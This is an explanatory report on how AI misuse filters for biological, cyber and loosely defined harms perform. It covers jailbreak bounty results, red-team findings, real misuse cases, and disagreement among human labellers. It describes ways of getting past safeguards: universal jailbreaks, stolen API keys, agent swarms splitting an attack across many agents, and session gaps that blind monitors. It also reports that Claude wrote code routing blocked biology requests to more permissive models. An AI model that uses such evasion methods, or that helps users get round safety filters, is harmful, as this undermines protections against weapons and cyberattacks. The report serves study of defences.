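There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break. The three designs, which all judge the question and answer together, had 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. If they were no better than the old design, a gap that large in their favour would appear about one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is wider than this suggests, because one skilled attacker can account for several bypasses and thousands of attempts, so the attempts aren't independent.

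For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The practice and higher top reward should have helped the attackers, which would make the newer filters' low rates more impressive. The lower pay for partial results may have led some people not to report a jailbreak that answered six questions, which would make the filters look stronger than they are. The designs also guarded different Claude models, though Anthropic considers the classifier the main determinant of robustness.

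The most dangerous outcome is a jailbreak that gets answers to all eight questions. Against the 2025 design, attackers found four that did so with at least half the unguarded model's detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the final system. For the cascade, Anthropic reports only that no jailbreak matched the unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. This is a weaker assurance, because a jailbreak could fall short of full detail and still reach half.

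According to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though Anthropic says this took substantial effort and automated tools. In 569,000 attempts, bounty participants had therefore missed a kind of attack that people with more skill and better tools could find. Anthropic doesn't say how the same experts fared against the final system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has since shown that attackers can automate much of the work of finding jailbreaks.

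### Results for other companies' models

OpenAI's published jailbreak tests for its latest models mostly measure how well the models themselves refuse, not how well filters work. For its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model against biological, cyber and violence-related jailbreaks without the filters that protect it in ordinary use. Other AI models wrote the attacks, and half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Astra refused at high rates and did better than earlier models.

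A harder test let the attacker adapt over several turns and counted the defence as a success only if the model resisted every one of a given number of attempts. This is closer to what a persistent attacker would do. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. These tests don't measure how often a filter behind the model catches what gets through. The recall figures that OpenAI published in 2025 for ChatGPT agent's filters are still more informative about this.

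In April 2026 OpenAI opened a biology bounty that did test the safeguards together. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, with testing from late April to late July. The offer covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These terms are harder to meet than Anthropic's were, because one prompt has to work on every question and a single flag disqualifies it. The bounty can therefore miss attacks that work on only four of the five questions or need adjusting for each one, though such attacks would still be useful to someone making a weapon.

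Companies' headline figures can be hard to interpret because they depend on which requests were tested. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. A model could refuse 98% of plain questions about anthrax but very few disguised ones.

Outside researchers have found large differences between models given the same prompts. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) sent ten commercial models 380 prompts, each in one plain and two disguised forms, and had two people rate each of the 11,400 answers. On the researchers' own set of 200 prompts, the median model gave unsafe answers to 33.8% of plain requests and 86% of those in the more effective disguise. Depending on the type of attack, Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers to between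 2% and 28% of prompts, and Mistral Small to between 89% and 96%. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming results. They also counted any unsafe answer, without comparing its detail with an unguarded model's, so their percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

Refusal training must have contributed to Opus 4's result, because the model's filters covered only biological weapons at release, while the prompts also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

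Another study shows that requests can go unchecked when nobody has written rules for them. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models with 631 requests to design toxic proteins based on natural toxins, mainly animal venoms. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and only five refused more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused all of them, and GPT-5 refused 97.5%.

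The researchers then ran each design through software that estimates whether it resembles a real protein and whether it is likely to be toxic. Their risk measure is the share of requests that produced a design judged to be both. It reached 50.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which refused 6.7% of the requests, and 31.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 22.2%. Some models refused nothing and still scored close to zero because they couldn't write a plausible protein, so a refusal rate alone shows little about danger. The risk measure doesn't show that any of the designs would work, since Quan and colleagues didn't make any of the proteins.

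Their study also found a weakness in output filters. The best language model they tried as a judge recognised only 17.5% of the designs that their software marked as risky. A protein design is a string of letters, and a filter trained on prose may not recognise a dangerous one. But the request describes in words what the protein should do. Quan and colleagues trained a small input filter on such requests, which reduced the risk measure to 0.5% or less for every model, though the filter was less effective when they reworded the requests.

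*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reported that an automated attacker also succeeded against more recent models, on 60% of its biology tasks with GPT-5.5 and 26% with Claude Opus 4.8.

### The chikungunya request and other cases from real use

Unlike red teamers, who know they are attacking a filter, the people a filter stops in ordinary use may think of themselves as scientists doing their jobs. Several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrate this.

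In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, so that it would spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, can help in developing vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of that combination, even though the classifier had blocked the exchanges.

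The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to language models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The developer saw Claude's blocks as a nuisance to customers and arranged for a competitor's model to answer what Claude wouldn't. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other affected companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks the platform was sending biology questions to more permissive models. Claude had written most of the code for this, after the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

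The filter worked as its designers intended, but the research continued. The block still helped by alerting investigators to a network they might not have found otherwise. It is less clear whether the block was correct. Anthropic withholds the researchers' names and doesn't claim that they meant any harm. If they were working on a vaccine, the filter blocked legitimate work, although it applied its rule correctly.

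In another case, filters limited the quality of help a user could get. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger Claude models blocked this kind of work, so every exchange used Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller and had looser safeguards. Anthropic judges that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than its best models could have. This is the report's strongest practical argument for filters, because pushing a determined user to a weaker model reduces the help they get even if it doesn't stop the project. That benefit depends on the user having no capable alternative, and a competitor's best model or next year's low-cost one may provide one.

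The filter let other requests through by design, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons and these requests came from experts doing original work. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, so the filter didn't intervene, though someone who knows which genes weaken a virus also knows which ones to preserve. Two more researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims.

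The toxin cases are hard to reconcile with the study by Quan and colleagues, in which two Claude models refused every request to design a toxin. Quan and colleagues asked for toxins outright, while the researchers on Anthropic's platform described their projects in mostly therapeutic terms, and this difference is the most likely explanation. If so, the safeguards responded partly to the stated purpose, which a user can lie about.

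Anthropic similarly says that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, because nobody can reliably read a user's intent from highly technical work. It proposes filters for the most dangerous content and verified access for the rest, meaning looser filters for people whose identity and institution it has checked. With Claude Fable 5, it also broadened its restrictions to cover a wide range of dual-use biology, which somewhat hinders ordinary researchers.

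These are Anthropic's own accounts of cases it caught, and they support policies it already favoured. The cases it missed might look different. Still, a company trying to make its filter look good would be unlikely to publish what happened next in the chikungunya case. Anthropic also says it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

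### From blocked answers to prevented weapons

All these tests measure answers, and none measures whether the filters achieve their aim of reducing the number of people who succeed in making a weapon.

Anthropic used a simple probability model to estimate how filters affect a whole weapons project, which it treats as a chain of steps. Based on its most successful red teamer in 2025, it assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and for twenty steps it is about 0.004%. Under these assumptions, even a filter that often fails reduces the chance of getting detailed help with the whole project by orders of magnitude.

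The result assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on one question will use it on the next, and a universal jailbreak by definition works on nearly all of them. An attacker can also retry a failed step, look it up or ask another company's AI. But a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong, so a few wrong answers may make the whole attempt fail without the person knowing why. Anthropic presents this model of the process as an illustration, not an estimate.

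The largest complication is that people can use other models instead. In Quan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 2.7% of the toxin requests and scored 43.3% on their risk measure, while the same company's GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and scored 0.3%. Open-weight models run without their developers' filters, so a filter on the strongest models withholds only the help that the best unfiltered model can't give. That help may be substantial for the hardest work and close to nothing for textbook knowledge.

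The size of the threat is uncertain too. When OpenAI put its biological safeguards on the reasoning version of GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. If the model couldn't, the filter prevented nothing there, however well it scored. The threat may also be larger than tests suggest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that don't appear when evaluators test either one alone. Most red-teaming results come from people typing questions into a chatbot, and a filter that does well in those tests may not recognise a harmful project spread across dozens of software calls.

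Nobody can run the direct experiment of comparing would-be weapon makers with and without a filter. A safer substitute would give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, let some use an unfiltered model and others a model whose filter treats the task as forbidden, and compare how far they get. That would at least test whether a model that scores half as many points on a rubric gives half as much help.

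## Why is cyber misuse harder to filter?

Experts can describe a cyberattack about as precisely as the making of a nerve agent, but the description of the attack also fits the daily work of a large profession. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and explain how they did it, and many software makers offer bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Programmers also ask chatbots about security flaws all the time, while almost no ordinary user needs help with nerve agents.

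A legitimate security test and a criminal attack can consist of the same actions. The difference is whether the system's owner authorised them, and a filter can't determine that from the conversation.

### One request from three people

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a flaw in some login code that would let a person in without a password, and to write a short program proving the flaw is real.

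The request might come from the developer who wrote the code. She wants to fix it before release and needs the proof because her manager dismissed her earlier warnings as theoretical. It might come from a tester at a security firm whose client contract covers that login page. Or it might come from a thief who copied the code from a badly secured server and plans to sell access to customers' accounts.

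The request and the ideal answer are the same for all three senders, so a better classifier wouldn't help, and the company has to choose one policy for the whole group. If one sender in 1,000 is a thief, blocking the request also turns away 999 honest people. That is worth doing only if the thief would cause at least 999 times as much harm as turning away one honest person, which is probably true for a bank's payment system but probably not for a hobbyist's website.

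Users can explain their circumstances, but in a chat, a security tester's real contract looks the same as a forged one. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore verify some professionals' identities outside the conversation and give them looser filters.

Cyber misuse is harder to filter than biological misuse in one respect, because an attacker can find out in seconds whether an answer works. In Anthropic's illustration of a weapons project, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has only about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. If the attacker could see which steps had failed and try each one up to five times, and the tries were independent, the chance of success would rise to 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, at each step and to about 90% for all ten. A filter that lets many answers through might therefore ruin a novice's weapons project but could merely slow down an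 intrusion. Retrying does produce more suspicious requests, which gives the company more chances to notice the account.

### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block and allow. It had just restored the model after US export controls led it to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The list sorts security work into four categories:

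| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of payment systems | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
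| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, working out what a piece of malware does | Allow, and treat any block as a mistake |

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner didn't intend.

Anthropic accepts that every security skill can serve both attackers and defenders. It prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, or whose possible harm is very high. This rule also prohibits some honest work. For example, professional testers regularly check whether an intruder could get past a client's antivirus software, but Fable 5's filter should block requests for help with this because attackers do it so often.

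Closely related tasks can be classified very differently. An analyst may ask Fable 5 to explain how a captured virus works, which is benign. But asking for help getting the virus to run properly in a test laboratory counts as debugging malware, which Anthropic prohibits.

The high-risk category covers the everyday work of penetration testers. Anthropic says that only context separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones, and that it expects to block them all "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Anthropic is in effect admitting that the classifier can't tell these cases apart, so it has chosen to turn away penetration testers, at least on its strongest public model, until it can identify them some other way.

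The list also affects what counts as an error. Scams, cheating in video games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets are outside the scope of these classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of them. A fraudulent email that Fable 5 helps to write therefore isn't a false negative for the cyber filter, even if the victim would call it a cybercrime.

### Why Fable 5 may look for some flaws and not others

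Anthropic lets Fable 5 look for many security flaws but aims to block "high-uplift" searches, meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find.

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and the security community has long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic notes that the US government agrees. If several public models can already find a flaw, filtering it from one model's output does little to stop attackers, who can use another model, but it leaves the software's owner worse off. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, the filter may be all that keeps attackers from learning about it. Anthropic blocks automated exploit writing more broadly, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or from the patch that fixes the flaw.

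This policy is sensible but hard to turn into a filter. A request like "Find the flaws in this file" doesn't show whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. Nobody can tell until the model has done the work, and a classifier would then have to estimate whether a rival model could have done the same. Anthropic doesn't explain how its classifiers make that judgement.

The line between high-risk and low-risk answers also moves whenever another company releases a better model. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in July might be within reach of several models by December, and the same answer would then count as low-risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly says that, across the field, a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Chemical weapons filters have less of this problem because the treaty's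 list of controlled chemicals changes slowly.

A more basic objection is that attackers don't need flaws that are hard to find. A model could do a great deal of damage by finding thousands of easy ones in thousands of poorly maintained programs, even if rival models could find them too. OpenAI gives this risk more attention. For users it hasn't vetted, it restricts "scaled agentic vulnerability research", meaning large searches run by AI agents, and the chaining of several exploits into one attack. Limiting scale also hinders defenders, though, since a company checking all of its own software needs a large search too.

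### The safety margin

Even after the categories are settled, Anthropic has to choose a threshold. Fable 5's classifiers have a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass.

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise be unsure about. It also makes some jailbreaks less damaging. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly, which could release something harmful if there were no margin but tends to release a request that was probably harmless anyway when there is one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all the jailbreaks reported against the model by the end of June were of this minor sort. The company has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

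Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because of what the model can do without its filters. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company expected the wide margin to frustrate users but accepted this to offer the model's other abilities to everyone. It also doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

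A wide margin blocks more harmless conversations in cybersecurity than in biology, because far more people work near the boundary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 0.5% are about biology close to the forbidden area and 30% are about software. If the margin blocks 1% of the harmless conversations in each group, it blocks about 500 on biology and 30,000 on software. Most of the 30,000 would come from people with no interest in security who are trying to get a program to work.

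Developers can also come under pressure to widen the margin after launch. When a report of a bypass led to the June withdrawal, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging, which the company said it would work to reduce.

Falling back to the older Opus 4.8 limits the damage. This works well for the low-risk category because, by Anthropic's definition, other models can already find those flaws. A developer whose request falls within the margin may get a somewhat worse and slightly slower answer, but should still get one.

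### Long agent sessions

Much security work now goes to agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent might list the machines on a network, read a settings file, log in to a database and copy a table. An administrator making a backup would take the same steps in the same order. A filter that checks one step at a time may miss a theft, because the harm depends on the whole sequence and on who owns the database.

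Checking every step also produces more false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent. Over a session of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.001% per step, fifty times lower. This may be partly why OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safety checks might wrongly interrupt long-running agents, including on work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

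Long sessions also give the filter more chances to catch a real attack. If each step had a 5% chance of setting off the filter, a 100-step attack would escape it only about 0.6% of the time. But this helps only if the attack's steps look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones. If they look the same as an administrator's, the filter will flag the administrator's sessions just as often.

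The natural remedy is to judge the session as a whole, but the company must then know which requests belong together. OpenAI has run into this problem with the separate monitor that checks Astra for harmful behaviour by the model itself. Some requests from developers' software arrive without anything linking them to earlier requests. The monitor still checks them, but it can't reconstruct the session or pause it automatically. A misuse filter that relies on session history would have the same problem.

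An attacker can also divide the work. One group that Anthropic caught used agent swarms, in which a lead agent splits a job among many other agents working at once. A filter that reads one agent's conversation checks only that agent's part of the job.

Account monitoring can link the separate parts of an attack, unless the attacker uses several accounts or someone else's. Criminals have begun to steal API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model. A stolen key gives them free computing power and makes their requests appear to come from a legitimate business. The account's history, which normally helps a reviewer tell a professional from a criminal, is then misleading. It is also less reliable when resellers send many customers' requests through the same accounts.

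Companies have started to look for patterns of behaviour as well as forbidden content. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous actors from the rest. According to Anthropic, a better sign was orchestration, roughly how far they had organised AI to coordinate and carry out the stages of an attack. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to look for such behaviour. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, and only cases with enough detail to analyse, so its findings may not apply to attackers who are good at hiding.

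### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards

OpenAI varies its cyber safeguards by model. It rates the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna one level below GPT-6 Astra, and gives them the safeguards it designed for the earlier GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI plans Astra's safeguards around whole operations. Its worst-case scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. It also plans for attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

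OpenAI uses the same two-stage check for cybersecurity as for biology. In higher-risk uses, it also runs probes, which it calls activation classifiers. If a probe detects signs that Astra is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a second check examines the text, and resumes it if the text is harmless. A false alarm therefore causes only a short wait, whereas in Anthropic's 2025 design it ended the answer.

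When an account shows enough warning signs, OpenAI can watch it more closely, apply stricter filters, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or ban it. The company calls this a coarse tool in a dual-use field. For apps built on its models, it invites developers to attach an identifier to each user, so that one person's misuse doesn't cut off the app's other users.

In OpenAI's own tests, how often Astra completed cyber requests depended heavily on the user's level of access. Under the standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. With the settings for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. On authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The developer in the earlier example, who wants to prove a flaw to her manager, would almost always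 fail under the standard settings and usually succeed under the Daybreak Blue settings. Reading her request more carefully would not have closed that gap. Vetted users still face limits, as Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of broader cyber requests under the Daybreak Blue settings.

In cybersecurity, an undisguised request that is fine from one person and dangerous from another is a harder problem than a forbidden request in disguise. Jailbreak tests cover only the disguised kind, and their results don't show clearly whether cyber misuse is harder to stop than biological misuse. With its filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and 97% to 98% of biological ones, while GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks and about 73% of the biological ones. The prompts were designed to beat older models, and the two sets may not have been equally hard.

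Google's policy is organised around capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines a critical level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked" levels in some domains. The version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in force since then, including at Gemini 4's release, groups cyber misuse with CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. The framework treats limits on what users can do with a model separately from protection of the model itself.

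These policies concern when a model needs protection. Research by Kramár and colleagues on Gemini's probes shows more clearly how a Google cyber filter works, but it predates Gemini 4, so the newer models may use something different. The probes read only the input, but a filter that reads an agent's whole prompt also reads much of the session, because the agent's earlier steps normally become part of its next prompt. The probes' performance on very long prompts is therefore especially important. The threshold tolerates more false alarms on security questions, which has an effect similar to Anthropic's safety margin.

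### Cyberattacks that used Claude

The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic eventually disrupted the activity in each case, but often after it had caused considerable damage.

| Attackers | What they did before Anthropic stopped them | Time reported |
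|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from one government body | No overall duration |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider and data on about 200 customers of another company | Used one stolen AI key for about three weeks |
| Chinese-speaking group | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new flaws | Found those flaws in a single month |
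| Russian-speaking criminals | Attacked about 30 AI companies | About four days |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political and related targets | A month, entirely on stolen AI keys |

Anthropic doesn't say when it detected each operation, so the last column is only a rough guide to how quickly it acted. In the hacktivist's case, at least, the activity continued for a month under other people's names.

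Late detection is a bigger problem for cyber misuse than for biology, where OpenAI expected to have weeks or months to find and ban an account. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the filter doesn't stop such an attack in progress, a reviewer the next morning can only warn the victim and close the account. The attacker may then move to an open-weight model.

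In most of the operations, AI agents ran searches, broke into systems and collected data themselves, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. But in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so a filter that looked only for large, unattended groups of agents would have missed them.

The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Anthropic concludes that AI has changed the economics of these attacks by doing work that once needed a skilled team. The hacktivist, working alone, used tens of millions of records to build a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. These attacks support the objection that attackers don't need flaws only the strongest model can find. A filter aimed at high-uplift searches would have let much of this activity through, although data theft and malware writing fall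 in Anthropic's prohibited category.

Some of the prohibited work still got through on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the attackers' requests its live filters blocked, so it's unclear whether the filters failed to recognise the requests or were set more loosely on those models. The cases do complicate the argument for fallback, because sending a blocked request to an older Opus model withholds Fable 5's special abilities, but attackers did serious damage with Opus models.

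Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but both models had limited availability. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, about nine weeks of the nine months covered by Anthropic's report, and Mythos went only to selected organisations. Attackers already using Opus also had little reason to rebuild their operations around a new model that blocked even routine security work. Cases of attackers trying Fable 5 and giving up would be stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but Anthropic describes none.

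## Can filters deal with bias, hate speech and other loosely defined harms?

A conversation rarely shows whether a system's owner agreed to an attack on it, but people who knew would mostly agree on whether a chatbot should help. People who know all the facts can still disagree about what counts as hate speech. Bias is harder still to filter, because each answer may be acceptable on its own and the harm may appear only when someone compares thousands of them.

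If the people who label a classifier's examples or write its rules disagree about what counts as harmful, the classifier learns an unclear boundary, and its measured error rate depends on whose labels the tester uses.

### From image fingerprints to bias

The table lists six harms, starting with the one that a written rule can define best.

| Harm | What a rule can rely on | What the rule leaves open |
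|---|---|---|
| Known child-abuse images | A match with an image already on file | Images that nobody has catalogued |
| Weapons recipes | Lists of controlled substances and the steps for making them | Much of ordinary biology |
| Hacking help | The technique or tool | Whether the system's owner agreed |
| Hate speech | An attack on people for their race, religion or similar traits | Who is speaking, and how harsh is too harsh |
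| Political slant | Some standard of balance | What a neutral answer would be |
| Bias | A comparison of many decisions | Whether any one decision was wrong |

Filters for known child-abuse images need no judgement when they run. Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), this works even after someone resizes, crops or recolours an image, but it can't detect new material. Deciding whether a new text sexualises a child takes judgement, though people rarely disagree about it. When annotators for *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) labelled such material twice, the labels matched 97% of the time.

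When a harm is rare, the percentage of items on which labellers agree can make them look more reliable than they are. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three native speakers check each tweet in a large sample for scams. The labellers agreed on more than 97% of tweets, mainly because almost none were scams. Researchers therefore prefer statistics such as kappa and alpha, which are 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For scams, kappa averaged 0.25 across eight languages.

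*IndicSafe* (2026), which covers chatbot safety in South Asia, compared an AI judge's labels with human ones for several harms. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for harmful instructions (a broader category than weapons recipes), 0.66 for hate speech, and 0.61 for both political manipulation and gender and caste discrimination. You'd expect agreement to be lower for more loosely defined harms, but this comparison is rough because the gaps are small and the humans reviewed only 5% of the data.

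People who judge hacking help disagree mostly about degree. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators graded 430 items of dual-use cyber content. Pairs of annotators gave an item the same grade only 52.5% of the time, but their grades were within one step of each other 86.8% of the time.

People disagree more about hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators also labelled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's written policy. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged by language from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

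People's judgements of political content depend partly on their own politics. Annotators for *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) labelled social media content about US elections, and those further to the right were more likely to call it hate speech. Agreement on that label was low, with an alpha of 0.18. Labels for political slant would presumably vary at least as much, because the labeller has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

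Agreement between annotators can fall close to chance on the vaguest harms. In tests for *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, kappa was 0.09 for answers that expressed pity and 0.18 for answers that erased disabled people. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Each annotator also gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own disability, so a company's choice of annotators affects what its filter learns.

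These studies used different material and different scales, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

### Can more labellers or longer rules settle it?

Labellers sometimes disagree because they are careless, and a company can correct for that by using more of them. Suppose each labeller gives the answer the company intended 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A flawless filter would appear wrong on 10% of cases if the company scored it against one labeller, and on about 3% if it were scored against the majority vote of three. Even 3% is more than fifty times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's final weapons filter refused, so the company couldn't use these labels to confirm that a filter was that precise.

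Voting is less helpful when people disagree about values. If 60% of the public considers a joke hateful and 40% doesn't, hiring a thousand labellers will only give a more exact estimate of the split. A majority vote would label the joke hateful and discard the minority's view.

Another approach is to write longer rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions with detailed documents that explain how to label borderline cases. Their document on harassment is over 300 lines long. When language models from different companies labelled real chatbot conversations using the short definitions, they disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the detailed definitions, disagreement among the most capable models fell below 3 per 1,000.

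This is a large improvement in consistency, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. For example, someone at the company decided that abuse in a story doesn't count if it has no real target, and the models applied that decision uniformly. People who disagree with the decision will also disagree with the labels based on it. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business, which has an interest in labels that customers can rely on.

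Their results also do not fully match the order in the table. Three people using the long documents failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations about non-violent crime, but on only 23 for hate speech. Non-violent crime covers everything from copyright infringement to drug making, and labellers often filed a case under a neighbouring category instead. A rule can therefore fail because it covers too much, even if nobody disputes the values behind it. The hate-speech figure probably understates the difficulty, because the test set had no hate-speech category and so may have contained few borderline cases.

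Tonneau and colleagues tested how well classifiers detect hate speech in ordinary traffic. Their sample represented one full day on Twitter in September 2022, when about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both few false alarms and few misses. GPT-5.1, which they gave instructions but no training examples, caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that weren't. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group, and others quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

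The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so in a sample of 10,000 tweets, a reviewer could read the top 320 and find about 15 of the 29 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to choose which tweets people review. They estimate that preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful English tweets this way would cost about 1.3% of the platform's global revenue. A chatbot company can't easily use human review in the same way, because its filter has to act before the user reads the answer.

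### Why a filter can't detect bias

Suppose an assistant screens job applicants and recommends 300 of 1,000 from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67.

A filter that checks one output at a time sees 500 recommendations and 1,500 rejections, any of which might be reasonable. To raise the ratio to 0.8, the assistant would have to recommend 40 more people from the second group, but the filter can't tell which 40 of that group's 800 rejections to block. It could catch a rejection that openly cites the applicant's sex or race, but an assistant can produce the same numbers while citing ordinary reasons, such as a gap in employment.

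US regulators use 0.8 as a warning line, known as the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that the gap must also be too large to put down to chance. The usual test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. In the example, p is 0.25 and z is about 5.2. If the assistant had seen only 100 applicants from each group and selected them at the same rates, z would be about 1.6, too low to count. An auditor would need roughly 145 applicants from each group before a gap of this size became detectable.

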